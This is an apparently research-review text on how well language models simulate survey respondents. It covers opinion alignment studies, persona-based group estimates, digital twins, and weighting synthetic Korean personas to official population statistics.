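Every one of the 60 demographic groups in the data was closer to the general population than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well off, well educated and not religious. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with the most recent post-trained model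 in the study.

| Similarity to | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The scores fell for every group here, including the liberals whom the post-trained model resembled most. Liberals' scores fell roughly half as much as those of very conservative people. The likely reason for the shared drop is that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is far too high even for Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the model tended to give the most common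 answer among liberals and moderates, and called the result close to a caricature.

The raters who helped to train OpenAI's models are one possible source of the tilt. The company had reported that they were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues noticed the resemblance but did not treat it as proof, because the production systems relied on other, unpublished data. Raters can't be the whole explanation, because all nine models, including base models never trained on ratings, represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly.

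The tilt also varied by subject. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. The group a model resembled most overall was also the closest on only 39 to 62% of topics, depending on the model. This makes it hard to describe a model as one implicit population with fixed shares, and weights chosen to correct its answers on guns might make its answers on religion worse.

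Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained Anthropic model and measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares probabilities option by option and ignores the order of the options. The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

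The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the closest country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Even when asked in Russian, the model gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

Most of this model's training text was in English, and its raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, so either the text or the raters could have produced the skew. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This hints that the skew came from elsewhere, perhaps the text, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

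### Separating the corpus from post-training

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B and of two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 59 economic questions that Pew asked in September 2019, each with four possible answers.

They gave the models two tasks. In the first, which they call emulation, the model answered each question 100 times in its own words, as an individual would, and a second language model assigned each reply to one of the four options. Base models continued an interview transcript that ended with the question. For post-trained models, the researchers gave instructions to produce answers reflecting the full range of American opinion and raised the sampling temperature, which makes output more varied. In the second task, estimation, the model stated what percentage of people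 would choose each option.

The table shows the errors when the prompt named no demographic group. The misplaced share (total variation distance) is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to match the public. Steps are the Wasserstein distance, as in OpinionQA.

| Model | Emulation: misplaced share | Emulation: steps | Estimation: misplaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 23.7% | 0.40 | 19.4% |
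| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 44.7% | 0.65 | 19.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 23.6% | 0.39 | 23.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 29.0% | 0.43 | 17.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 25.3% | 0.39 | 20.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 42.9% | 0.65 | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 13.0% |
| 25% for every option | 25.1% | 0.55 | 25.1% |

One could read the emulation results as splitting the error between the corpus and post-training. On that reading, the corpus accounts for the roughly 24% of answers that the base models misplace, and post-training adds another 21, 5 and 18 percentage points for the three pairs. The two sources would then contribute similar amounts of error in two of them.

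However, the base models' part of the error is not a clean measure of the corpus, because some of it comes from problems unrelated to which Americans write on the web. Only about 80 of the 100 replies per question were usable, so even a perfect simulator would misplace around 7% of answers by chance. A language model sorted the replies, and its choices matched a human expert's on 74% of a test sample. The survey dates from 2019, while the models were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025. The interview prompt for the base models did not mention the United States, so a British or Indian answer would also have fit.

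The base models' advantage also looks smaller when compared with the last row. By misplaced share, two of the three did only slightly better than a guess of 25% for every option, and the largest did slightly worse, though their wrong answers tended to fall closer to the right ones on the scale. That guess would score about 0.82 on these questions under the OpinionQA formula. Santurkar and colleagues' base models scored around 0.8 on a different and much larger set of questions, so some of their apparent closeness to the public may have come from spreading probability over the options.

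The main further effect of post-training seems to be a loss of variety. By one measure of shared word pairs, the post-trained models' replies resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies did, despite the higher temperature. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a single character, a helpful assistant, which then plays the respondent, but they acknowledge that post-training may just make output less random. Under either explanation, changing the mix of people can't fully restore the variety, because disagreement is missing within groups as well as between them. When the prompt did name a group, such as Republicans, the base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

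Yet when the prompt named no group, the post-trained models' direct estimates were at least as good as those of their base versions, and much better than their own emulated answers. When prompts that named a group are included, the smaller Olmo model is an exception, with its post-trained version misplacing 28.5% of answers on average and its base version 27.8%. Post-training evidently doesn't erase what a model has learned about public opinion, so a default answer can be badly skewed even when the model could have given a fair estimate of the public's view. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, gave the best estimates, but its developer has not released a base version, so nobody outside the company can compare the two. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test which groups the default answers resembled most, so their study doesn't show whether newer models still lean towards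 liberal and well-educated Americans, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

A hundred default answers are repeated draws from one model under one prompt, not a sample of a hundred people. No age, region or education is attached to any of them, so they cannot be weighted to match the population. Even a perfect match with the public would not show that the model represents each group's opinions accurately, because composition error and within-group error can cancel, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

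## Comparisons of simulated group members with real survey respondents

When a prompt includes the persona of a group member, a researcher can compare the model's answer with the answers of real people in that group. Any gap is within-group error, which weighting can't correct.

In an early comparison, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and conservatives. ChatGPT's average ratings came close to the survey's, but its ratings varied less than real people's. The researchers then used regression to estimate how each trait, such as age or party, relates to warmth when the other traits are equal. They found that 48% of ChatGPT's coefficients differed significantly from those for real people, and 32% of these (about 15% of all coefficients)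 had the opposite sign. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) observe in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers have mostly cited the study for its accurate averages.

### Errors without a stable direction

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found no consistent lean in models' answers to four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. If there had been one, researchers could have measured it on old questions and subtracted it from answers to new ones. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, summarise what Boelaert and colleagues called "machine bias": the answers varied too little between groups, and the groups that a model represented best changed from question to question and from model to model.

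The lack of variation helps explain why the groups a model matches best change from question to question. A model that gives nearly the same answer for everyone will be close to whichever groups happen to hold that view on each question.

Errors that change direction from one question to another are hard to correct. Suppose a model overstates support among people over 65 by 8 points on one question and understates it by 8 on another. Subtracting the first error from the second estimate would leave that estimate 16 points too low. More generally, if errors average zero, are equally large and are unrelated across questions, this kind of correction doubles the average squared error. Morris and colleagues tried combining several models for Verasight, which might have cancelled some errors, but saw no improvement.

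Even reordering parts of the prompt can change the errors. Shor and colleagues tested 18 models against a large US election survey and found that reordering the facts in a profile, with the wording unchanged, could move the overall estimate by ten points or more. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reversed the order of the answer options on US questions, which changed about 10% of the predictions from two Claude models, compared with only 1 to 3% when they ran the same prompt twice.

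### Population Fidelity

Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the machine-bias results and developed three scores, each from 0 to 1, to describe what a simulated population gets wrong. All three use the distance between two sets of answers. This distance is the average number of steps between them, as in OpinionQA, divided by the largest possible number of steps. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between two percentages.

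accuracy = 1 − average distance between the model's and the survey's answers for the same cell

adaptability = the smaller of A and 1/A, where A = median distance between cells in the model ÷ median distance between cells in the survey

structure = rank correlation between the model's and the survey's distances over all pairs of cells (0 if negative)

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. In the invented example below, three groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question.

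| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20% | 40% | 80% | 47% | | | | |
| Model that flattens | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 0.78 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates | 10% | 35% | 95% | 47% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Model that misplaces | 40% | 80% | 20% | 47% | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that reverses | 80% | 60% | 20% | 53% | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

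The first three models get the overall figure exactly right but get the groups wrong in different ways. One weakness of the method is that the structure score compares how far apart the groups are and ignores which is higher. The model in the last row therefore still scores 0.81 overall, even though it reverses the order of the groups.

Da Silva and colleagues reused the personas and survey data of Boelaert and colleagues, which cover five countries and three waves of the World Values Survey. Country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status divide the respondents into 687 cells, or 639 for the question on ideology. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open-weight models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. For most models, the researchers both read off the probability of each answer option and sampled full replies. This gave 164 combinations of model version,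 question and method.

The median accuracy was about 0.83, but the median structure score was about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. The models were usually not far from a cell's real answers, but the similarities and differences they produced between cells had almost no relation to those in the survey. The structure score does not fully penalize reversals, which makes this result worse for the models.

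Even the models' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because giving every cell the survey's average answer matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. That simple rule scores between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, also tested three leading models on ten US and Canadian surveys and reports that their answers for each group were less accurate than the survey average. The two results are not fully independent, since Ratto also worked on Population Fidelity.

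A researcher with a new question can't use this rule, because the survey average is what they want to know. The comparison also penalizes a model that gets the pattern of group differences right but the overall level wrong. Such a model would still have a high structure score, but hardly any models had one.

Sampling noise in the survey probably explains some of the low structure scores. With so many cells, some contain few real respondents, and chance makes their answers differ more than their opinions do. Even a perfect model would then score below 1. This noise can't easily explain why the models did worse than the survey average, since a model with the right answer for each cell should beat that average wherever groups really differ.

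Da Silva and colleagues also tested a possible repair, a version of CultureLLM, which trains a model further on one country's answers to the World Values Survey. They applied it to the six open-weight models, once for Germany and once for Mexico, with none of the four test questions in the training data. The average overall score fell slightly, by 0.024 for the German versions and 0.014 for the Mexican ones. Within Mexico, the Mexican training brought the average answer 0.038 closer to the real average on the 0-to-1 scale, but the overall score fell by 0.010. In both countries, the typical model's variation between groups moved further from the real amount.

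This is to be expected, because the training data consisted of national averages, which contain no information about groups within a country. But in a trial on one small model, structure was still the weakest score after training on subgroups' answers.

### Groups with the largest errors

The direction of a model's errors may be unpredictable, but the errors tend to be larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Shor and colleagues found much worse results for rare combinations such as Black Republicans, although researchers and journalists have promoted synthetic respondents as a way to study people who are hard to reach.

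Pew Research Center tested the method on its own survey panel in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a "digital twin" of each panel member by giving a model the person's demographic profile and earlier answers. They then had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. The twins' answers gave poor estimates of overall public opinion, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A general lean to the left would not easily explain the large errors for both groups, because Black Americans mostly vote Democratic.

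Simulated survey totals can be close to the real ones even when the estimates for subgroups are far off. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarises an early test in which simulated totals on familiar political questions were within four percentage points of the real ones, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest subgroups. Part of that 30-point error may be noise in the human sample, since a subgroup of 30 real people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

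These patterns complicate weighting. People with less education and lower incomes write less of the web than their share of the population would suggest, so a correction for the skew will usually give them more weight. If the model is also least accurate about them, weighting gives more influence to its worst answers, as in the earlier example of the model that answered 75 and 45. A researcher who knows which groups have large errors knows whose answers to distrust, but to correct those answers, the researcher must also know whether they are too high or too low.

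### Group differences that are too small or too large

Researchers disagree about whether models make groups too alike or too different. Weighting corrects too little if the simulated groups are too alike and too much if they are too different, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that language models made the differences between groups much too small. They gave eleven open-weight models the demographic profiles of respondents to two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity, plus eight of each person's earlier answers. For pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five points, the typical model produced a difference about a fifth as large as the real one. An ordinary statistical model with the same information recovered 74% of the real difference on inequality and 55% on national identity.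 It was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so it can't be used for a new question, but its results show that the profiles contained much more information than the language models used.

Chen and colleagues found that language models exaggerated the differences between groups. They compared four models' answers with those in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For each question and trait, they measured the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real respondents' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

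Part of the disagreement comes from which differences the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues left out groups that barely differ, while Chen and colleagues included them. A model that separated every pair of groups by 15 points would halve a real difference of 30 points and triple one of 5, so leaving out the small differences would show flattening and including them would show exaggeration. Real models aren't this simple, but the low structure scores in Population Fidelity suggest that their group differences often bear little relation to the real ones, which would have a similar effect.

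The method of collecting answers also affects the differences between simulated groups. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each option. If a researcher instead takes one answer per persona, and the model nearly always gives the likeliest one, two groups that would say yes 55% and 45% of the time end up at about 100% and 0%. Groups at 80% and 60% both end up at about 100%. A model can therefore exaggerate some group differences and erase others in the same survey. Pew's twins show signs of this. According to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers nearly universal.

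Chen and colleagues' figures should also be discounted somewhat, because the share of variation that a trait explains grows with the square of the gap between group averages. If two equal groups say yes 60% and 40% of the time, group membership explains 4% of the variation. If a model's simulated groups say yes 80% and 20% of the time, the gap is three times as large, but membership explains 36% of the variation, nine times as much. A rise from 1.5% to 67% therefore means that the groups' averages are roughly seven times as far apart, if the overall spread is unchanged.

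The models' gaps are also subject to more sampling error than the real ones, because they come from only about 100 personas per question rather than a full survey. That leaves about 14 personas in each of the seven categories of political views. A model whose answers had nothing to do with politics could show a gap of more than 30 points between the highest and lowest category by chance, and political views would seem to explain about 6% of the variation. The models' median excess on the US survey was 3 to 10 percentage points, so much of the typical effect could be noise, although the result for banks is far too large to be explained this way.

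Subject matter explains some of what remains. The typical model in Wang and colleagues' study reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Simulated differences by household income were 71% as large as the real ones on the inequality survey, whereas differences in attitudes between religious groups vanished. Da Silva and colleagues, whose personas included neither party nor ideology, found too little variation in 43 of 52 combinations of unmodified models, questions and methods. The other nine had too much variation, and all concerned religious attendance or social trust.

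When the persona includes politics, models rely on it heavily. Shor and colleagues found that party drove the answers on every issue they studied, but found much less evidence that the models used other traits correctly. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic Personas Distort the Structure of Human Belief Systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that the simulated answers were much more closely related to one another than the real ones. Real conservatives often hold a few liberal views, and simulated conservatives seem to do so less often.

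Models also respond to traits that make little difference to real people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) varied one persona trait at a time and found that every demographic field affected the models' answers. That would produce splits between simulated groups where real groups agree. In an example from Chen and colleagues, World Values Survey respondents with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the model's simulated respondents differ by 74.

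Ratto found that the same models made both kinds of error, depending on the topic. On some questions they erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. The first result seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that models preserve differences in circumstances. One possible reason is that savings depend closely on income, which the profile includes, while access to a service depends on things a short profile leaves out.

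Weighting moves an estimate in the wrong direction when a model reverses the difference between two groups, but not when it only gets the size of the difference wrong. In the inequality survey, Roman Catholics are 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of Wang and colleagues' eleven models put atheists higher. If a pool of personas has ten percentage points too many atheists and ten too few Catholics, correcting the mix should raise the estimate by 3.4 points, but with those seven models it would lower the estimate.

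Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. In the five model families that Wang and colleagues ran at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences on inequality. But the best model they tested reproduced only about 60% of those differences, compared with 82% for the statistical model. They also tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, so the problem isn't limited to old or small models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the more capable Claude model exaggerated the influence of demographic traits more than the smaller one did.

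### Whether richer profiles help

Short personas give a model little except labels to work with, but whether more detail improves its answers depends on the type of detail. Wang and colleagues tried personas from NVIDIA's US collection, a counterpart to the Korean one that Song and Hong audited. When they raised the number of traits from four to nine, adding details such as exact age, occupation and city, the estimates for the population and its subgroups became worse than with no profile at all. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports a "blue-shift" in which richer persona descriptions make the simulated opinions more progressive. Invented details can bring in the model's own assumptions about what such a person is like.

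Prompting a model with real information about real people is a better test, but the model may not use that information. Wang and colleagues paired each respondent's eight earlier answers with someone else's demographic profile. The group differences in the models' responses mostly followed the swapped profile rather than the respondents' real groups, which suggests that the models relied more on the profile than on the earlier answers. On inequality, the typical model reproduced 36% of the real differences when the researchers sorted its responses by the swapped profile, and 12% when they sorted them by the respondents' true traits.

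The effect was especially strong for stock ownership. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When a prompt stated one of these incomes, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points depending on the stated income, but by only 2 points depending on the person's real income.

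The largest test of digital twins is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-4.1 to create a twin of each person from more than 500 of their answers, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and behaviour in experiments. It then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The studies included unpublished work, so the model couldn't have memorised all the results.

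The twins' accuracy was 75%, compared with 63% for random answers. Accuracy here means one minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Twins given only 14 demographic traits were about as accurate as those given all 500 answers. The extra information improved the correlation between twins and people, but only to about 0.2 on average. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. The twins with more information were better at ranking people from low to high, but their answers were not much closer to people's actual answers.

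Ranking people is useful for some purposes. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need real answers from about 180 participants in each new study to match the twins' correlation. A population estimate depends on averages, however, which the full profiles didn't improve. The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from a sample of about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

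The later journal version likens the twins to "funhouse mirrors", and Scimex's news release on it, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, lists five distortions: the twins stay too close to the generic model, give stereotyped answers, represent educated and well-off people better than others, are more optimistic than people about human behaviour and technology, and are too rational. Weighting can't remove the optimism if all groups share it.

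Interviews may work better than questionnaires as a basis for simulating respondents. Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of more than 1,000 people from long interview transcripts. On the General Social Survey, the simulations reached 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right.

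Park and colleagues' result looks much stronger than that of Peng and colleagues, but the measures differ. In an earlier test, Peng and colleagues' questionnaire-based twins reached 88% on a measure similar to Park and colleagues', so a high figure doesn't rule out the weaknesses that the 19 new studies exposed. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across the questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which requires a model to tell people apart. A model can do well on Park and colleagues' measure just by knowing which answers are popular, because most people agree with some statements and most disagree with others.

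A revised version of Park and colleagues' work, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tests the simulations for the same five distortions. Richer self-reports reduced most of them but did not eliminate them. Accuracy varied less by education, income and ideology than it did with demographic profiles alone, which is the most important improvement for weighting. When simulations used both interviews and surveys, their answers also matched the real person's answers more often than they matched a prediction from that person's demographics. Excessive rationality decreased in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma.

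Even if twins become accurate, they can't represent people who never took part. Each twin needs a real person willing to answer questions at length, for an average of 145 minutes in Peng and colleagues' study. A panel of twins therefore has the same coverage error and nonresponse as the human panel behind it, and still needs weights to correct them. Its main advantage is that researchers can ask it new questions without contacting the human panel again.

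## Experiments that reweight simulated populations to official statistics

Researchers can weight a panel of synthetic respondents using only the personas and a table of population counts. The million Korean personas that NVIDIA released in April 2026 are a good test case, because two studies have compared them with official statistics and a third has used them to simulate a national survey with known results.

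### Total variation distance

Song and Hong measured the mismatch between the personas and the population with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share among personas − share in population|, summed over all cells.

In the earlier example with four cells, the population shares were 20, 30, 10 and 40%, and the sample shares were 30, 30, 20 and 20%. The differences are 10, 0, 10 and 20 points. The distance, earlier called the misplaced share, is half their sum, or 20 points. This is also the largest error in the share of any group made up of whole cells. Graduates have this error, since they are 50% of the sample and 30% of the population. Raking halves the distance to 10 points, and cell weights reduce it to zero.

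The distance also limits how much weighting can change a result. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest shares of yes answers in any cell. In the example, the cells range from 40% to 80% yes, so weighting could move the estimate by at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and the actual change was 5 points.

The distance between the Korean personas and the April 2026 resident register is 1.81 points across the 204 cells, as reported earlier. Weighting the whole file to that register would therefore change any simulated yes-or-no result by less than two points, regardless of the model used. A file with the right totals for sex, age group and province but no relation between these traits would be 5.20 points from the register.

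Raking left 0.73 points of this distance, and cell weights could remove the rest because every cell contained at least 246 personas. The weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24, and the effective sample size fell by about 0.2%. Using single years of age raises the number of cells to 2,754 and the distance to 4.21 points, and cell weights can't remove all of it because 25 cells have no personas.

### The choice of official statistic

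The figure of 1.81 points depends on which official count is the benchmark. Song and Hong repeated the comparison with other dates and other definitions of the population.

| Official statistic | Distance from the personas |
|---|---|
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 points |
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 points |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals | 0.56 points |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 1.42 points |
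| 2025 census, Korean nationals | 1.39 points |

The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreigners who live in Korea. The census counts people who usually live in the country, with or without foreign residents. A random sample of one million Korean nationals from the 2024 census would typically differ from that census by 0.45 to 0.57 points, so by this standard the personas are about as good as a random sample.

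The date matters because South Korea is ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the personas, compared with 15.20% of adults on the register in January 2025 and 16.30% in April 2026. The shortage of older people in the April comparison therefore seems to come from the data being out of date rather than from any difficulty in generating older personas. The register itself moved by 1.60 points in those 15 months, more than twice its distance from the personas in January 2025.

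The right reference depends on the study. Korean election pollsters weight to the register because it describes the electorate, while a study of everyone living in the country should include the 1.9 million adult foreign residents. NVIDIA doesn't document the tables, dates or population definitions it used, so users have to run the comparison themselves.

### Traits that match separately but not together

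Song and Hong examined three traits whose combinations the file reproduces well. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, had already found much larger errors in other combinations. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each affect a persona's occupation independently. Bae compared the resulting occupations with official employment statistics.

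| Women's share of | Personas | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |

The personas' occupations are free text, so these shares depend partly on how Bae sorted about 2,000 job titles into official categories. A second classification, based on manual review, gave similar gaps.

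The personas are even less accurate on military service. Because service is compulsory, Bae estimates that 26 to 29% of South Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are, and the share is higher for men in their early thirties. The personas' fields of study are also only loosely related to their jobs. In a survey of university graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional occupations, compared with 40% of the personas with such degrees. The survey dates from 2018 and covers recent graduates, but restricting the personas to ages 23 to 26 widened the gap.

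The problem also occurs outside Korea, though its size varies. In NVIDIA's US collection, women make up about half of construction labourers, 12.5 times the real share of 4%. In the French collection, all six occupational groups fell within Bae's tolerance when compared with the labour force survey.

Weights for sex, age and province can't correct these combinations. Even if every male machine operator got the largest of Song and Hong's weights and every female one got the smallest, women would still be about 23% of the group. Since official counts exist, a researcher could instead weight by sex and occupation together and give the women in this group a weight of about a third. Military service would be harder to correct because each young soldier would need a weight above ten, so a few personas would represent a large part of their generation.

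### A Korean panel with the right mix of sex and age

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested how a simulated population answers after its demographic mix is corrected. They drew about 8,000 of the NVIDIA personas and had two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's South Korean model K-EXAONE, answer as them. The eight yes-or-no questions covered the use of services such as YouTube, messaging apps and generative AI. Kim and Cho then weighted the answers by sex and age group to match the Korea Media Panel Survey, a 2024 government survey of 8,693 people.

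After weighting, the average error was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE, while sampling error in the human survey was below one point for each question. For example, 13.7% of the human sample used generative AI, compared with about 40% in Gemini's answers and 37% in EXAONE's. Real use rose to 31.6% in 2025, so the models' answers may partly reflect a later year than the one simulated. But when Kim and Cho simulated the 2025 survey, the average error rose to 19.4 points for Gemini and 15.2 for EXAONE.

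On one question, weighting made Gemini's estimate much worse. The survey asked users of video streaming services whether they watched short-form videos, and 69.6% said yes. Gemini's unweighted estimate was 42.5%, and weighting lowered it to 29.6%, probably because Gemini's answers exaggerated the effect of age. Few of its older personas reported using streaming services, so few of them counted towards this question. Weighting raised older people to their real share, which gave more influence to Gemini's mistaken answers that they rarely watch short videos. EXAONE's answers varied less with age, and weighting only lowered its estimate from 57.6% to 57.1%.

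The wording of the question mattered more than the weights. In Korean, the survey's term for short-form video suggests subscription services like Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's personas answering yes rose from 32% to 77%. They did not test the new wording on people, so part of this change might also occur in a human survey.

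The next table gives the average error within the 14 groups defined by sex and age.

| Estimate for each group | Gemini | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with sex and age only | 22.3 points | 22.1 points |
| Full persona | 18.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Survey's overall average, used for every group | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |
| Full persona, corrected with 30% of the survey | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |
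| The same 30% of the survey, used directly | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

The full personas did better than the short ones, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that more detail from NVIDIA's US personas made estimates worse. But the two tests covered different subjects, and Kim and Cho's full personas added education, occupation and region as well as life stories, so the stories may not explain the improvement. The full personas were still less accurate than assuming that all groups were the same. Part of the error for teenagers comes from an age mismatch, since the youngest personas are 19 and the survey includes younger people, but leaving teenagers out barely changed the average.

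For the fourth row, Kim and Cho used 2,598 real respondents to estimate how the panel's error varied with age and sometimes sex, then subtracted it. This removed about 70% of the error, but the respondents' answers alone gave better estimates. The corrected panel was more accurate only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real respondents, depending on the model, and by at most 2.3 points over the best estimator that used human answers alone. Corrections learned in 2024 left errors of 12.0 and 13.1 points in 2025, whereas reusing the 2024 survey results would have left an error of 6.7 points.

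### Errors that all groups share

Random silicon sampling, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches the population more crudely. It draws each trait separately from its distribution in a survey, so the totals for each trait are right but the traits are unrelated to one another, much as with the occupations in the Korean file. It can produce a very liberal Republican as easily as a very conservative one. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used it to create 5,441 synthetic respondents with traits drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They put ten questions to two Llama models and GPT-4.1-mini.

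On nine of the questions, one end of the scale is more socially acceptable, such as wanting more government help with health insurance. The models' answers were closer to that end than people's were, by an average of 22, 12 and 19% of the scale. That end was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the gap may partly reflect the models' political leaning.

Chapala and colleagues examined three questions in more detail, on racial diversity, refugees and income inequality. GPT-4.1-mini's answers leaned towards the socially acceptable end of the scale in every subgroup they checked, so reweighting the subgroups can't remove the error.

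Changing the question worked somewhat better. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reduced the average gap by 6% of the scale for the smaller Llama model and 4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The larger Llama model showed no reliable change. Adding a request for sincere answers, which is standard practice in surveys of people, increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by about 6%.

### How much the persona changes the answer

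Weighting changes the results only if a model's answers differ between the groups being weighted. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers with and without personas on 31 World Values Survey questions, using eight traits including age, education, income and religion. The table shows how often a model's answer matched that of the real respondent.

| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
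| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | not applicable |

Neither difference between the two columns was statistically significant. Accuracy barely changed on most questions and shifted more on a few. With Llama, personas raised accuracy from 34.7% to 36.6% for people with low incomes and lowered it from 37.9% to 36.7% for those with medium incomes. The answers may have changed even where accuracy stayed similar, since new correct answers and new errors can cancel out. Both models are small, and Llama-2 is several generations old.

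Chapala and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed parts of the profile from GPT-4.1-mini's prompts. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Traits in the profile | Mismatch with people's answers |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.090 |
| All except ideology | 0.098 |
| All except ideology and party | 0.186 |
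| None | 0.265 |

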